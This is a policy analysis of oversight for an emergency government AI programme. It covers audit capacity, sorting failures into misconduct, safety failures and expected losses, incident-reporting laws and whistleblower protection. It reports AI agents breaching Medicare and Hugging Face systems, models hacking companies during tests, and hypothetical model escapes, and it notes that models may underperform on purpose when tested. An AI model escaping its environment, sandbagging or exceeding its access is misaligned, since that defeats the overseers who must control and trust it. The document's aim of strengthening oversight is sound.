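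Ueland's conflict of interest is serious. GAO has repeatedly found that the budget office withheld money unlawfully, and Peters accused that office of refusing to cooperate with GAO's audits during Ueland's time there. As comptroller general, he would oversee audits of decisions he had helped to make. He told senators he would be nonpartisan, and he has more than two decades of experience in Congress and the executive. If he proved partial, though, the 15-year term would work against Congress, because it would protect him as firmly as it protected his predecessors. If Democrats came to distrust GAO, its reports on an AI programme would lose much of their value, since GAO can't order anyone to act on them.

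GAO's budget outlook is less alarming than it was in the spring. A Senate draft would give GAO $860 million for fiscal 2027, almost 6 percent more than in 2026 and the amount it requested. *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026) reports that in May a House committee backed a 25 percent cut and a ban on GAO suing over withheld funds without Congress's specific approval. Neither version is law, and GAO is running on the same stopgap funding as the Energy Department.

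Even the full $860 million would pay for about 10 percent fewer staff than GAO had at the end of fiscal 2024. Brown told a House subcommittee in March that more than 120 people had taken a first round of offers to retire early or leave with a payment, and that about 45 more had applied for the latest round, according to FedScoop's *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures*. She said the losses were particularly severe in the information technology group, whose skills would be needed to audit an AI programme. Brown also warned that GAO might take longer to start new audits. In an emergency programme, a delay of a few months could mean auditors arrived after the first big contracts were awarded and had to work out what the managers had originally promised.

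## Telling misconduct, safety failures and expected losses apart

Auditors who arrive in time will still find many failures, because the programme is trying new things in a hurry. Overseers then have to decide whether each failure is misconduct, a safety failure or an expected loss. Managers will hide failures if overseers treat every one as a scandal, but misconduct will spread if overseers excuse every scandal as a result of working quickly.

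Both mistakes weaken the same incentive. A manager whose project has failed can report it and accept a certain penalty, or conceal it and risk a penalty if someone finds out. Conscience aside, the manager does better by reporting only if

*chance of discovery × penalty for concealment > penalty for failure*

To deter officials from hiding a failure when the chance of discovery is 30 percent, the penalty for concealment must be more than 3.3 times the penalty for failure. If overseers punish honest failures and cover-ups equally, officials do better by concealing failures unless discovery is certain. Concealment is also the better choice if overseers forgive cover-ups but punish failure. Secrecy makes discovery less likely, so a secret programme needs an even wider gap between the two penalties. This is an argument about incentives, not a measured effect, and many officials would report honestly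 even at some disadvantage to themselves.

### Three questions

Three questions can sort most cases:

1. Did anyone break a rule or conceal a fact? If so, there was misconduct, and investigators should find out who was responsible.
2. Did a system or safeguard fail to work as claimed? If so, there was a safety failure, and engineers should find the cause before anyone relies on that system again.
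3. Did the programme disclose the risk before it committed the money? If so, and the answers to the other two questions are no, the failure is an expected loss. Auditors should compare it with the forecast, and there is no reason to punish anyone.

One event can involve both misconduct and a safety failure, so overseers should ask all three questions every time. The question about disclosure comes last because warning that a project might fail doesn't permit anyone to lie about it. If all three answers are no, the programme has had an unforeseen loss. A poor forecast isn't misconduct, but the programme's managers should explain why they didn't foresee the loss.

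### Solyndra and the other loans

In September 2009, the US Energy Department guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a Californian company that planned to build a solar panel factory. The company drew more than $500 million over the next two years. In September 2011 it laid off 1,100 people and filed for bankruptcy.

The department was lending to projects that commercial lenders considered too risky, so some were bound to fail. Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, an agency must estimate what each loan will cost the government over its lifetime and set that money aside at the start:

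*cost of a loan = present value of expected payments out − present value of expected payments in*

When a loan is likely to default, the government expects to receive less, which raises the loan's estimated cost. GAO's *DOE Loan Programs* (2015) examined 34 loans and guarantees worth about $28 billion, for which the department had set aside $4.56 billion. By November 2014, five had defaulted, at an estimated cost of $807 million, or 3.7 percent of the money paid out and about 18 percent of the amount set aside. The department's cost estimate for the whole portfolio, including the defaults, had fallen to $2.21 billion.

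By these figures Solyndra looks like an expected loss, but most of the improvement came from a single loan to a carmaker whose credit rating had risen. The department first estimated the cost of its guarantees for solar factories at $58 million, and by 2014 it had raised the estimate to $591 million. Solyndra also belonged to a group of 27 Recovery Act guarantees whose estimated cost had risen from $1.40 billion to $1.88 billion. Whether the losses stayed within the forecast therefore depends on which loans are counted, and an agency that can choose the group afterwards will usually find one whose losses did.

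The Department of Energy Loan Programs Office's *Portfolio* puts actual and estimated losses at $1.03 billion by 30 September 2025, or 2.1 percent of the $49.0 billion paid out. Two years earlier, the office's *Accelerating Portfolio Growth* gave the same $1.03 billion, which was then 3.1 percent. The rate fell because the office had lent almost $16 billion more, and the newer loans have had little time to fail. Borrowers have also paid $6.2 billion in interest, but this isn't profit, because the figure leaves out the government's own borrowing costs.

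Still, the office sensibly judges itself by whether losses across the portfolio stay within budgeted estimates, since it can't expect every loan to succeed. The lowest credit rating the office normally accepts implies about a 49 percent chance of default over ten years, according to GAO's *DOE Loan Programs* of May 2025. Three of the five projects that had defaulted by 2014 started with that rating.

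Solyndra's honesty is a separate question from the portfolio's good results. After a four-year investigation, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found in *The Department of Energy's Loan Guarantee to Solyndra, Inc* (2015) that the company had given the department inaccurate and misleading statements, both when it applied and while it drew the money. The office called the conduct of Solyndra's officials "at best, reckless and irresponsible" and at worst a deliberate effort to deceive.

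The most important statements were about customers. According to Power Magazine's *OIG*, Solyndra told the department in late 2008 that it had four sales contracts worth more than $1.4 billion over five years. At least one of those customers had already told the company that it wouldn't buy more panels without a large discount. Solyndra's own filing with the financial regulator described agreements that didn't commit customers to buy until they placed an order. The inspector general's staff noticed the discrepancy in 2010 and began the investigation. Firm buyers matter a great deal to a lender. None of the five projects that defaulted had a long-term contract guaranteeing its sales, while GAO found no defaults among the 21 that had one.

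The department also missed warnings. About a week before the deal closed, an employee told senior loan officials that another departmental report forecast a cost of $2.50 a watt for rooftop solar systems by 2015, compared with $3.19 projected for Solyndra's product. A consultant played down a contract change that had essentially freed one customer from having to buy more panels. Staff told investigators they had felt "tremendous pressure" to process applications.

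Solyndra's side disputes the finding of deception. Fox News quoted a denial on the executives' behalf that cited subsidised Chinese panels as the cause of the company's collapse. A former FBI agent who examined the company's books concluded that the Energy Department was fully aware of the risks, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The Justice Department declined to prosecute anyone, so no court tested the inspector general's findings. That decision doesn't refute them, since prosecutors need evidence strong enough to sustain a criminal conviction.

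On the inspector general's evidence, Solyndra was a case of misconduct as well as a failed investment. The department had set money aside in case an honest borrower failed. But even if it understood the market risk, it couldn't properly estimate the risk that the borrower was concealing without knowing the truth about the contracts. Falling prices might have ruined Solyndra even if it had told the truth. The false statements would still have been misconduct if the company had prospered and repaid the loan, though they probably wouldn't have led to a four-year investigation.

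An independent audit in 2012 found little of the waste that critics had alleged in the loan programmes. But the laws and regulations behind the programmes set no requirements for oversight or reporting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit fails to turn up waste in federal loan guarantee programs* (2012). Congress had required a forecast of losses but not updates on the borrowers. In June 2011, Solyndra claimed "excellent progress" to a House committee, although it was on course to miss a revenue target by 15 percent.

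### Warp Speed's vaccine candidates

Operation Warp Speed planned for failure more openly. Its scientific head, Moncef Slaoui, and Matthew Hepburn of the Defense Department explained the strategy in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020. Guts and Growth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy* quotes them as saying they chose two candidates for each of four vaccine technologies because developing eight in parallel would raise the chances of delivering 300 million doses in the first half of 2021. Slaoui told the Pulitzer Center that using different technologies would "reduce the risk of complete failure".

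The arithmetic supports him. Suppose each candidate has a 40 percent chance of working, which is an invented figure. If the candidates succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

*1 − 0.6⁸ = 98 percent*

But vaccines that share a technology may share its flaws. If both candidates on each technology always succeed or fail together, the programme has four chances instead of eight, and the figure falls to 87 percent. If all eight used one technology and always succeeded or failed together, it would be only 40 percent. In all three cases, almost five of the eight candidates fail on average. An overseer who counted failures would rate the three programmes equally, although the first is very likely to produce a vaccine and the last probably won't.

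Before the results came in, a draft report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also predicted that at least four of the candidates would fail in large trials, according to IAVI's *Four US Coronavirus Vaccine Trials Will Fail, Health Advisers Predict*. Officials had by then planned to support seven. *Operation Warp Speed pledged to do the impossible* describes how the government was paying companies to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. A failed candidate could therefore leave behind a stock of useless doses, a risk officials accepted to save months. The programme had spent about $10 billion on development and factories when the Pfizer and Moderna candidates were still in trials. Both later proved more than 90 percent effective in early results, according to Simunaci's *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe*.

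A candidate that didn't protect people would thus have been an expected loss. A contaminated batch would still have been a safety failure, and hiding a side effect would still have been misconduct, even if officials had repeatedly warned that candidates might fail.

Warp Speed doesn't quite pass a strict version of the third question. The government had already announced six of its eight candidates when Slaoui and Hepburn's article appeared, so it had committed much of the money before it explained the odds in that journal. They published before the results of the large trials were known, which made it hard to adjust their expectations to fit. An AI programme could do better by giving its overseers a forecast before it signs the contracts.

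### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967, a fire in an Apollo spacecraft killed the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin contained a good deal of flammable material and was filled with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure. The hatch opened inwards and took at least 90 seconds to remove.

The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) describes a safety failure to which many people contributed. Nobody had classed the test as hazardous, although NASA had commissioned research on fires in oxygen. Officials believed they had removed every source of ignition, and years of successful tests in pure oxygen had made them complacent. Because they considered the test safe, they had no fire or medical teams standing by, and the first firemen arrived almost nine minutes after the alarm.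 Some of the fatal choices had been reasonable. For instance, engineers had rejected a quick-opening hatch because it might have opened by accident in space.

The fire wasn't an expected loss. Everyone knew spaceflight was dangerous, but a general warning of danger doesn't disclose the risk of a particular test its organisers have treated as safe. The committee also didn't find that one person was to blame. If the matter had ended there, the right response would have been the changes NASA's engineers made, including restricting flammable materials and designing a new hatch.

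The scandal came from a document that NASA had not told the committee about. In late 1965, Major General Samuel Phillips, who directed the Apollo programme, reviewed the work of North American Aviation, the company building the spacecraft, because it was late and over budget. On 19 December he sent the company's president a severe critique.

Senator Walter Mondale asked about the review at a hearing a month after the fire. NASA officials replied with statements such as "I know of no unusual General Phillips report." By 9 May, the committee had obtained the document from an unofficial source, and NASA's witnesses were calling the review "an extraordinary effort". According to Mondale, officials from NASA and the company disputed whether it was a report or only some notes, although its title was "NASA Review Team Report". This is one angry senator's account, but two Republican colleagues, Edward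 Brooke and Charles Percy, also complained of NASA's lack of candour.

NASA testified that the problems Phillips found had nothing to do with the fire. Senators Brooke and Percy did not claim otherwise, but they pointed out that the spacecraft had been on the production line during his review and that nobody had identified the exact source of ignition. They could reasonably want to judge the connection for themselves. NASA's evasive answers made a possible link look worse than it may have been.

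NASA's silence before the fire is harder to classify. The committee thought that NASA should have told it about the contractor's problems in 1965, but cited no specific rule that NASA had broken. The evasive answers in 1967 are a much clearer case of concealment, because by then senators had asked. NASA's administrator, James Webb, had a fair argument for keeping some dealings with contractors out of public view, since reviewers may write less frankly if they expect their words to be published. The committee accepted this as a reason not to publish everything, but not as a reason to keep serious problems from Congress.

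Brooke and Percy wanted to replace the general duty to keep Congress informed with thresholds. They suggested that NASA promptly report any major contract, such as one above $20 million, if it was heading for a 15 percent overrun, if the contractor repeatedly missed major deadlines, or if its problems required an exceptional review. The last condition would have covered the Phillips review. Clear thresholds make misconduct easier to recognise, because an official who fails to report a contract that crosses one has broken a rule and can't plead that the matter seemed routine. The two senators worried that a broader duty would produce more paperwork than the committee could take in. Mondale thought this was already happening, and accused NASA of "swamping Congress with engineering details and starving it for policy and management information".

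### Three hypothetical AI cases

The following cases are invented, but a government AI programme could plausibly face all of them.

Suppose a programme spends $200 million on a training run and gets a model no better than the one it already had. If the managers had warned that some large runs would probably fail, and this failure was within that forecast, it is an expected loss. If they had given no such warning, it is an unforeseen loss. But if engineers found in the second week that much of the training data was corrupt, and a manager told them to carry on and keep it out of the weekly report, the manager committed misconduct, which caused the loss of the money spent after that week. Auditors can't distinguish these cases by examining the finished model, so they need dated records of who knew what.

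In the second case, testers find that a model refuses 98 percent of dangerous requests in English but only 70 percent of the same requests in less common languages. The programme's report to Congress gives only the English result. Every sentence in the report is true, but legislators who read it will misjudge the danger. If the programme claimed earlier that the safeguard worked in all languages, the lower score shows a safety failure, whether or not anyone reports it.

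Whether omitting the lower score was misconduct depends on the test plan and what the writer knew. If the agreed plan required both scores, the omission broke a rule. If it didn't, overseers should ask whether the writer knew of the lower score and whether a reader deciding on the model's release would have needed it. A writer who knew of the score and knew that the reader needed it concealed a fact, much as Solyndra did when it left out relevant information. The hardest case is when testers honestly believed that bad translations had spoiled the second test. They may have been right to distrust the result, but they should have reported it with their doubts. If reports had to include every planned variant, overseers wouldn't have to guess at motives.

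In the third case, a model gets out of its test environment and reaches an outside computer. Engineers notice within an hour and tell their managers. The rules require that the overseers be told within 24 hours, but the managers wait nine days because they want to understand what happened first. The escape is a safety failure even if the model did no harm. The delay becomes misconduct after 24 hours.

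Overseers should investigate the fault in the test environment separately from the managers' delay in reporting it. The engineers did what the programme needed them to do, and punishing them along with their managers would teach the next team to keep quiet. The managers could argue that an early report might have been wrong, but they could have sent one marked as provisional. The delay shouldn't take over the inquiry, because dismissing the managers won't repair the test environment.

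### Declaring losses in advance

Managers who can describe some failures as expected will be tempted to describe all of them that way. They may call a failed run "research", an escape "a learning experience", and a misleading report a slip made in a hurry. Overseers can't prevent this by asking after a failure whether anyone expected it, because managers can nearly always say they did.

A loss should count as expected only if the programme declared it in writing before committing the money. A statement that AI research is uncertain would be too vague, because it would cover any loss. The programme should state what may fail, how often and at what cost, and specify the group of projects this applies to, so that nobody can choose a more flattering group later.

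For example, a programme might plan ten training runs at $100 million each and declare a 30 percent chance that each will yield nothing useful. The expected loss is three runs, or $300 million. If the estimate is sound and the runs fail independently, there is only about a 5 percent chance that six or more will fail. The declaration could therefore treat up to five failures as expected and require an explanation for a sixth. The explanation might be innocent, such as a software fault shared by the runs, which would make failures cluster and six less surprising. But the programme would then have to disclose the fault.

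Managers could still protect themselves by forecasting absurdly high losses. An office can more easily stay within its estimates if they are high, and the energy loans may have benefited somewhat from this, since their expected cost fell by more than half. The credit law partly discourages inflated estimates because they reduce how much an agency can lend. If Congress appropriates $100 million to cover losses, an agency can lend $1 billion at an estimated cost of 10 percent but only $500 million at 20 percent. An AI programme could likewise be required to reserve the money it expects to lose, leaving less for other work. Someone independent should also check the estimates, as the White House budget office does for the loans.

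Declaring a safety failure in advance shouldn't excuse it. A programme might honestly forecast two model escapes a year, and overseers would want to know that before approving the work. But each escape would still show that a safeguard had failed, and engineers would have to find out why. Congress can agree on taxpayers' behalf to risk $300 million on training runs that may fail, but it is much less clear that it can accept the risk of an escaped model on behalf of people who have never heard of the programme.

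Parts of some declarations would reveal weaknesses to a rival, so the programme could file those parts with cleared overseers instead of publishing them. As with a baseline, managers should be free to revise a forecast if the original stays on file, but the revision should apply only to money they haven't yet committed.

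## Reporting safety failures and protecting those who report them

Overseers can classify a failure only after they hear about it. They may hear about it because a rule requires the programme to report it, or because an engineer decides to speak up. A programme needs to plan for both, since managers can ignore a rule and few engineers will speak up if doing so would end their careers.

### When a state project would have to report

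*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a reporting system for a US project to build AGI under direct government control. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project should exist. Interviews with experts informed the proposal, but nobody has tried it.

Technical teams would report at fixed intervals, such as every quarter. They would also report whenever the project increased its "effective compute" by a set multiple or a model showed one of a list of dangerous capabilities. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. For example, if a team finds a way to get the same result with half the computing power, its effective compute doubles on the same chips.

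AI companies were already using compute steps when she wrote. OpenAI set the step for new tests at a doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at four times and Google DeepMind at six times. The choice has a large effect on how often anyone hears from the engineers:

*number of reports = log(total growth) ÷ log(step), rounded down*

If effective compute grew 64-fold, a project would report six times with OpenAI's step, three times with Anthropic's and twice with DeepMind's.

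When effective compute grows steadily, most reports would fall due on the quarterly schedule. Even the smallest of these compute steps would be reached before the next quarterly report only if effective compute grew more than 16-fold in a year. The compute trigger matters more when a project starts a training run far larger than its last one. Such a run may pass several steps between two quarterly reports, and the engineers would have to report while they could still change the run.

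The capability trigger is the most direct of the three, but it depends on someone testing for the right capabilities. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the government about plans to train models using more than a set amount of computing power, but, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, it never required them to run particular tests or report particular capabilities. A model may also underperform on purpose when it detects a test, so it is worth keeping the other two triggers even when the results look reassuring.

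She would set the threshold for reporting a capability well below the threshold for stopping work, so that leaders have time to decide. The size of the gap depends on how fast the model is improving:

*smallest safe gap = weekly improvement × (weeks between tests + weeks needed to report and decide)*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's success rate on a test of bioweapons knowledge rises by three percentage points a week. If the project tests every two weeks and needs four weeks to examine a report and act, the rate could rise 18 points before the project responds. Engineers must then report at 32 percent or lower if work has to stop at 50 percent. This calculation fails if the model improves in a sudden jump, which Hastings-Woodhouse considers possible. She therefore wants very low reporting thresholds until researchers have better tests, though these would produce more false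 alarms and the problems that come with over-reporting.

### The emergency channel

Quarterly reports are too slow for emergencies, such as a model breaking out of its test environment. For these, Hastings-Woodhouse borrows from the Critical Information Communications system, or CRITIC, which US agencies have used since 1959 to warn the president and other senior officials of urgent threats. According to a declassified CIA report she cites, CRITIC cut the average time for a message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour in its first year.

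The best public description of how the channel worked dates from 1979. Any government official could write a message, but only the National Security Agency could transmit it. The agency's automated system sent the message to every recipient at once and held back less urgent messages. The State Department still runs exercises in which staff try to deliver a message in under ten minutes. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a similar channel for reporting dangerous AI capabilities, open to contractors as well as officials, with regular drills.

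The early record is encouraging, but it covers only the delivery of messages. Someone must first recognise that an event is an emergency, which is easier for an intelligence officer watching troops cross a border than for an engineer looking at an odd line in a log. The recipient must also know what to do. A fast channel shortens only the delivery time, which may not be the longest part of the delay.

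### What would have to go on to legislators

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that reports of safety failures go to the project's board, named officials in the executive branch, an internal audit team and a risk-monitoring team. No one in this chain is required to tell Congress. A legislature that set up such a project would have to require by law that it receive the reports too.

The extension could be modest. Legislators and their cleared staff could receive the full quarterly reports, including the result of every planned test and a signed statement when there was nothing to report. Without that statement, they couldn't tell whether there was nothing to report or a report was missing. Notice of a compute step would be most useful before a large run begins, because a committee can question a plan more easily than a run that has already used half its budget. When a model crossed a reporting threshold,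 notice could follow within a few days, since the reporting threshold is set below the stopping threshold to allow that time.

In an emergency, the first report needs to be much shorter. A single page, marked as provisional, could state when the event happened, when someone noticed it, which system and safeguard were involved, and whether the problem was continuing. It should also state whether any person or organisation outside the programme was affected and, if so, whether they had been told. It need not explain how to reproduce the failure. A fuller report could follow within 15 days, and a final one once the engineers had found and fixed the cause.

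A committee probably doesn't need the first message within the hour, as the president would, because legislators can't halt a training run in the middle of the night and would mostly be waiting for news. Hearing within 24 hours would be soon enough for them to call officials in, ask for records to be preserved and send an auditor. But CRITIC's practice of sending one message to everybody at once is worth copying, because adding a committee to the address list takes no extra time and removes the delay in which managers might soften the wording.

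Congress would need someone on duty in a secure room to receive such a message, and it has no settled arrangement for AI. House members from both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a rapid-response body for AI malfunctions. It will rely on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. Those contacts may be useful, but the caucus is an informal group with no right to be given information.

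### Deadlines in AI incident laws

Several governments already require AI developers to report serious incidents. Their deadlines differ by a factor of 15, partly because they grade incidents differently.

| Law | First report due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency services office, or for the 24-hour report a suitable authority such as the police |
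| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay", which a voluntary code interprets as 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The European code has the most useful structure for an emergency programme because it lets a company report what it knows early and correct it later. A company that signs the code sends a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

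A short reporting deadline achieves little if the definition of an incident is narrow. California's definition covers theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, only if somebody is killed or injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophe and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Many near misses would not count, including escapes that a legislature would want to know about.

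Legislators also receive this information indirectly. Starting in 2027, California's emergency services office must send the state legislature a yearly summary, but it is anonymous and combines the incidents. A member could learn that there had been four serious incidents without learning which company had three of them.

None of these laws would reliably apply to a federal emergency programme. A state generally can't regulate a federal agency, and the EU act exempts systems used exclusively for defence or national security. Congress has considered its own rules, but for companies. The Great American AI Act, a draft released in June 2026, would require the largest developers to report critical incidents to federal regulators, with fines of up to $1 million a day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Its sponsors later split it up, and the part on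 catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July.

The FRONTIER Act would combine incident reports with outside reviews and replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, has been rewriting it to widen incident reporting and to override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes, according to the Politico reporting that Lau and colleagues cite. A Senate bill from Mark Warner would create a voluntary reporting system. At the start of December, neither bill was law, and the Super Intelligence Force was still reviewing how companies notify agencies of breaches.

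### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

The delays are unusually well documented because the Australian government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the sequence of events.

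| Stage | Australian dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Breach until OpenAI had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| Record until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Email until the agency's security staff saw it | 10 to 11 September | 1 |
| Sighting until the prime minister's office knew | 11 to 19 September | 8 |
| Prime minister's office until the parliamentary hearing | 19 September to 6 October | 17 |

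A channel like CRITIC would have done little to shorten the time between the breach and the day the prime minister's office heard of it. OpenAI's warning sat for about 35 hours in an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, which was less than 2 percent of that time.

A legal deadline would have helped more. If the law had required OpenAI to tell the government within 72 hours of recording the breach, Australia would have known by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. With a 15-day deadline, it would have known by 27 August. But the incident apparently injured nobody, so a law using California's definition probably wouldn't have required a report.

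A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have applied during the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet found the breach. It found the breach only when it reviewed old agent runs after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reports should therefore give both the date of an event and the date someone noticed it. An overseer could then see whether the programme was finding its own failures faster, and managers who put off calling something a "discovery" would have to explain the gap between the two dates.

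Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at the hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, but had since learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). His explanation is plausible, and well-meaning managers in a government programme would give the same one. A provisional first report would remove the need to wait for more facts.

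Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitored training runs in real time and had reported a later breach in New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is only one incident, and OpenAI reported it under national scrutiny, but it suggests that detecting breaches sooner can save far more time than sending reports faster.

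He also accepted that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. An emergency programme would be in the same position as OpenAI but would have stronger reasons to keep quiet. If a secret American model entered an ally's health system, officials might treat the breach as a state secret. The law should require the programme to tell its overseers whether it has informed the victim and, if it hasn't, who decided not to.

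The Australian government had its own reasons to keep the breach quiet. A briefing for the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, on 18 September called the breach "low impact" and warned of media interest. The agency's security chief wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. The next day, an aide to the minister suggested bringing in the country's AI Safety Institute "as we will get asked when they were advised". The aide was right about being asked, and the institute seems to have been informed sooner because officials expected awkward questions.

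Most members of parliament learned of the breach from the prime minister's public announcement in late September. At the hearing they could question the company, though its head, Sam Altman, declined to attend. They received the messages showing how the warning had moved through the government only on 23 November, after Senator Fatima Payman had asked for them. A reporting law that applied only to companies would not have covered how the government handled the warning.

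### The Hugging Face disclosures

News of the Hugging Face breach came out much faster, mainly because the victim noticed it. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI said its agent was responsible and had been running in an evaluation for which the company had deliberately left some safeguards off. Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Three days later, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests.

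The companies made all these disclosures publicly, and legislators read them along with everyone else. This was quick, but each company chose what to include. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the first independent accounts of OpenAI's records on 26 August, 41 days after the first disclosure and on the same day that OpenAI published its own.

The outside reports were an improvement on a company describing its own failure. But no US law gave METR or Redwood a right to those records, so their access depended on OpenAI's cooperation. METR called its investigation "brief". A secret programme might have no outside company like Hugging Face to raise the alarm and no outside researchers with clearances. Congress could pass a law requiring the programme to admit a named technical team within, say, five days of a serious failure. The team would examine the failure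 and report to the committees and the managers at the same time.

### Recording a dissent and resolving it

Some warnings are about a decision rather than an event. An engineer may think a test is too easy or a planned run is reckless, while her managers sincerely disagree. Several US agencies have dissent channels for such disputes, which Hastings-Woodhouse divides into two types. Reporting channels make leaders aware of an objection but leave them largely free to ignore it, while resolution channels require the agency to examine the objection and try to settle it.

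The State Department's Dissent Channel mostly records objections. That suits foreign policy, where no panel can prove that a diplomat is right to object to a war. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for resolving "differing professional opinions" suits technical questions better. A three-person panel reviews the objection, and the objector can appeal against the outcome. Ideally the panel's members know the subject and come from outside the objector's chain of command. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers this model for an AI project and would draw the panel from the internal audit team.

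The Commission's process can be slow. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly its senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the equipment could withstand newly discovered earthquake risks. The Commission rejected his view and then, in September 2014, his appeal. The plant kept running throughout. The Commission may well have been right about the engineering, but an AI project could train and deploy a model in less time than his case took. A panel in an emergency programme would need a deadline for ruling before the disputed decision took effect.

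The panel should also send its conclusion to the legislature's technical staff, with the objector's reply attached. Otherwise, a dispute about whether the whole project was safe would be settled within the project. Even a rejected objection can help overseers because it records what managers knew and when.

To protect objectors from retaliation, Hastings-Woodhouse would let a surrogate speak for them before the panel. This should help in a large department, but much less if only four people saw the relevant test, because managers can guess who complained. Most agencies forbid retaliation, but fear of it still deters staff from using channels for raising objections. The US Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal employees' complaints, has said it is "untested" whether whistleblower law covers these channels. Congress could settle this by naming them in the law.

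### Whom the law protects now

Several laws protect American whistleblowers, and an engineer's protection depends on who employs her, who receives her report and sometimes which agency classified the information.

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal employees. It protects reports of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Employees can even take some classified information to Congress, if an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it doesn't reveal intelligence sources or methods.

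Employees of federal contractors have similar protection under a law that Congress passed as a pilot in the defence bill for 2013 and made permanent in 2016. They can report to a member of Congress, an inspector general or GAO, among others. An emergency programme built on contracts would give many AI engineers stronger protection. Employees of AI companies without such contracts rely mostly on a patchwork of state and federal laws that protect reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. Dangerous AI development is often legal, so these laws may not protect people who report it.

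People with security clearances are more exposed to retaliation, because a manager can punish them by questioning their clearance, and they can't do their jobs without it. In 1988 the Supreme Court limited the power of outside bodies to review the reasons for clearance decisions. Later rules forbid agencies to revoke a clearance in retaliation, but employees have to rely mainly on appeals within the executive branch.

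Staff and contractors of the intelligence agencies have separate and generally weaker protection, and they can't take a claim of retaliation to an ordinary court. To send Congress an "urgent concern", they normally start with an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to pass it on. The process can therefore take three weeks even when everyone obeys the law, which is a long time for a warning about an AI system to wait. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine for about three weeks beyond the deadline, because the Justice Department had advised that it didn't meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. Congress has since left that judgement to the inspector general.

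An order that President Trump signed on 20 November 2026 made federal contractors a less dependable source of information for Congress. It requires contractors and subcontractors to tell the White House about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch. Higham (2026) reports in *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* that they must also withhold communications that officials consider privileged. A company that disobeys could lose its contracts and its eligibility for new ones.

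The White House argues that the order protects the president's confidential deliberations from congressional overreach. Presidents of both parties have claimed this privilege, though the Los Angeles Times article *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026) notes that it is far from absolute. In an emergency AI programme, the order would give the officials responsible for a project early warning of a committee's questions and a say in the company's answers. An executive order can't cancel a statute, so contractors' employees keep their legal protection. But an engineer whose employer might lose its largest customer has one more reason to hesitate before reporting a safety failure. If Congress wants companies to report safety failures to it directly, it should require this in the law that creates the programme.

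### What counts as a substantial and specific danger

AI researchers often worry about harms that haven't happened yet and may never happen, so their legal protection when they report them depends heavily on how courts read the phrase "substantial and specific danger". In a case brought by Teresa Chambers, a former chief of the US Park Police, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might come and how serious it would be. Chambers had told a newspaper that staff shortages were making parks and a busy road less safe. She eventually won and got her job back in 2011.

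Suppose an engineer reports that a model can reach the internet through a specific flaw in its test environment, and that the next test starts on Monday. She should have a strong case. Her colleague reports that the company's training method will, within a few years, produce models that deceive people. He may be right, and the harm he fears is much worse, but he will struggle to show that it is likely or imminent.

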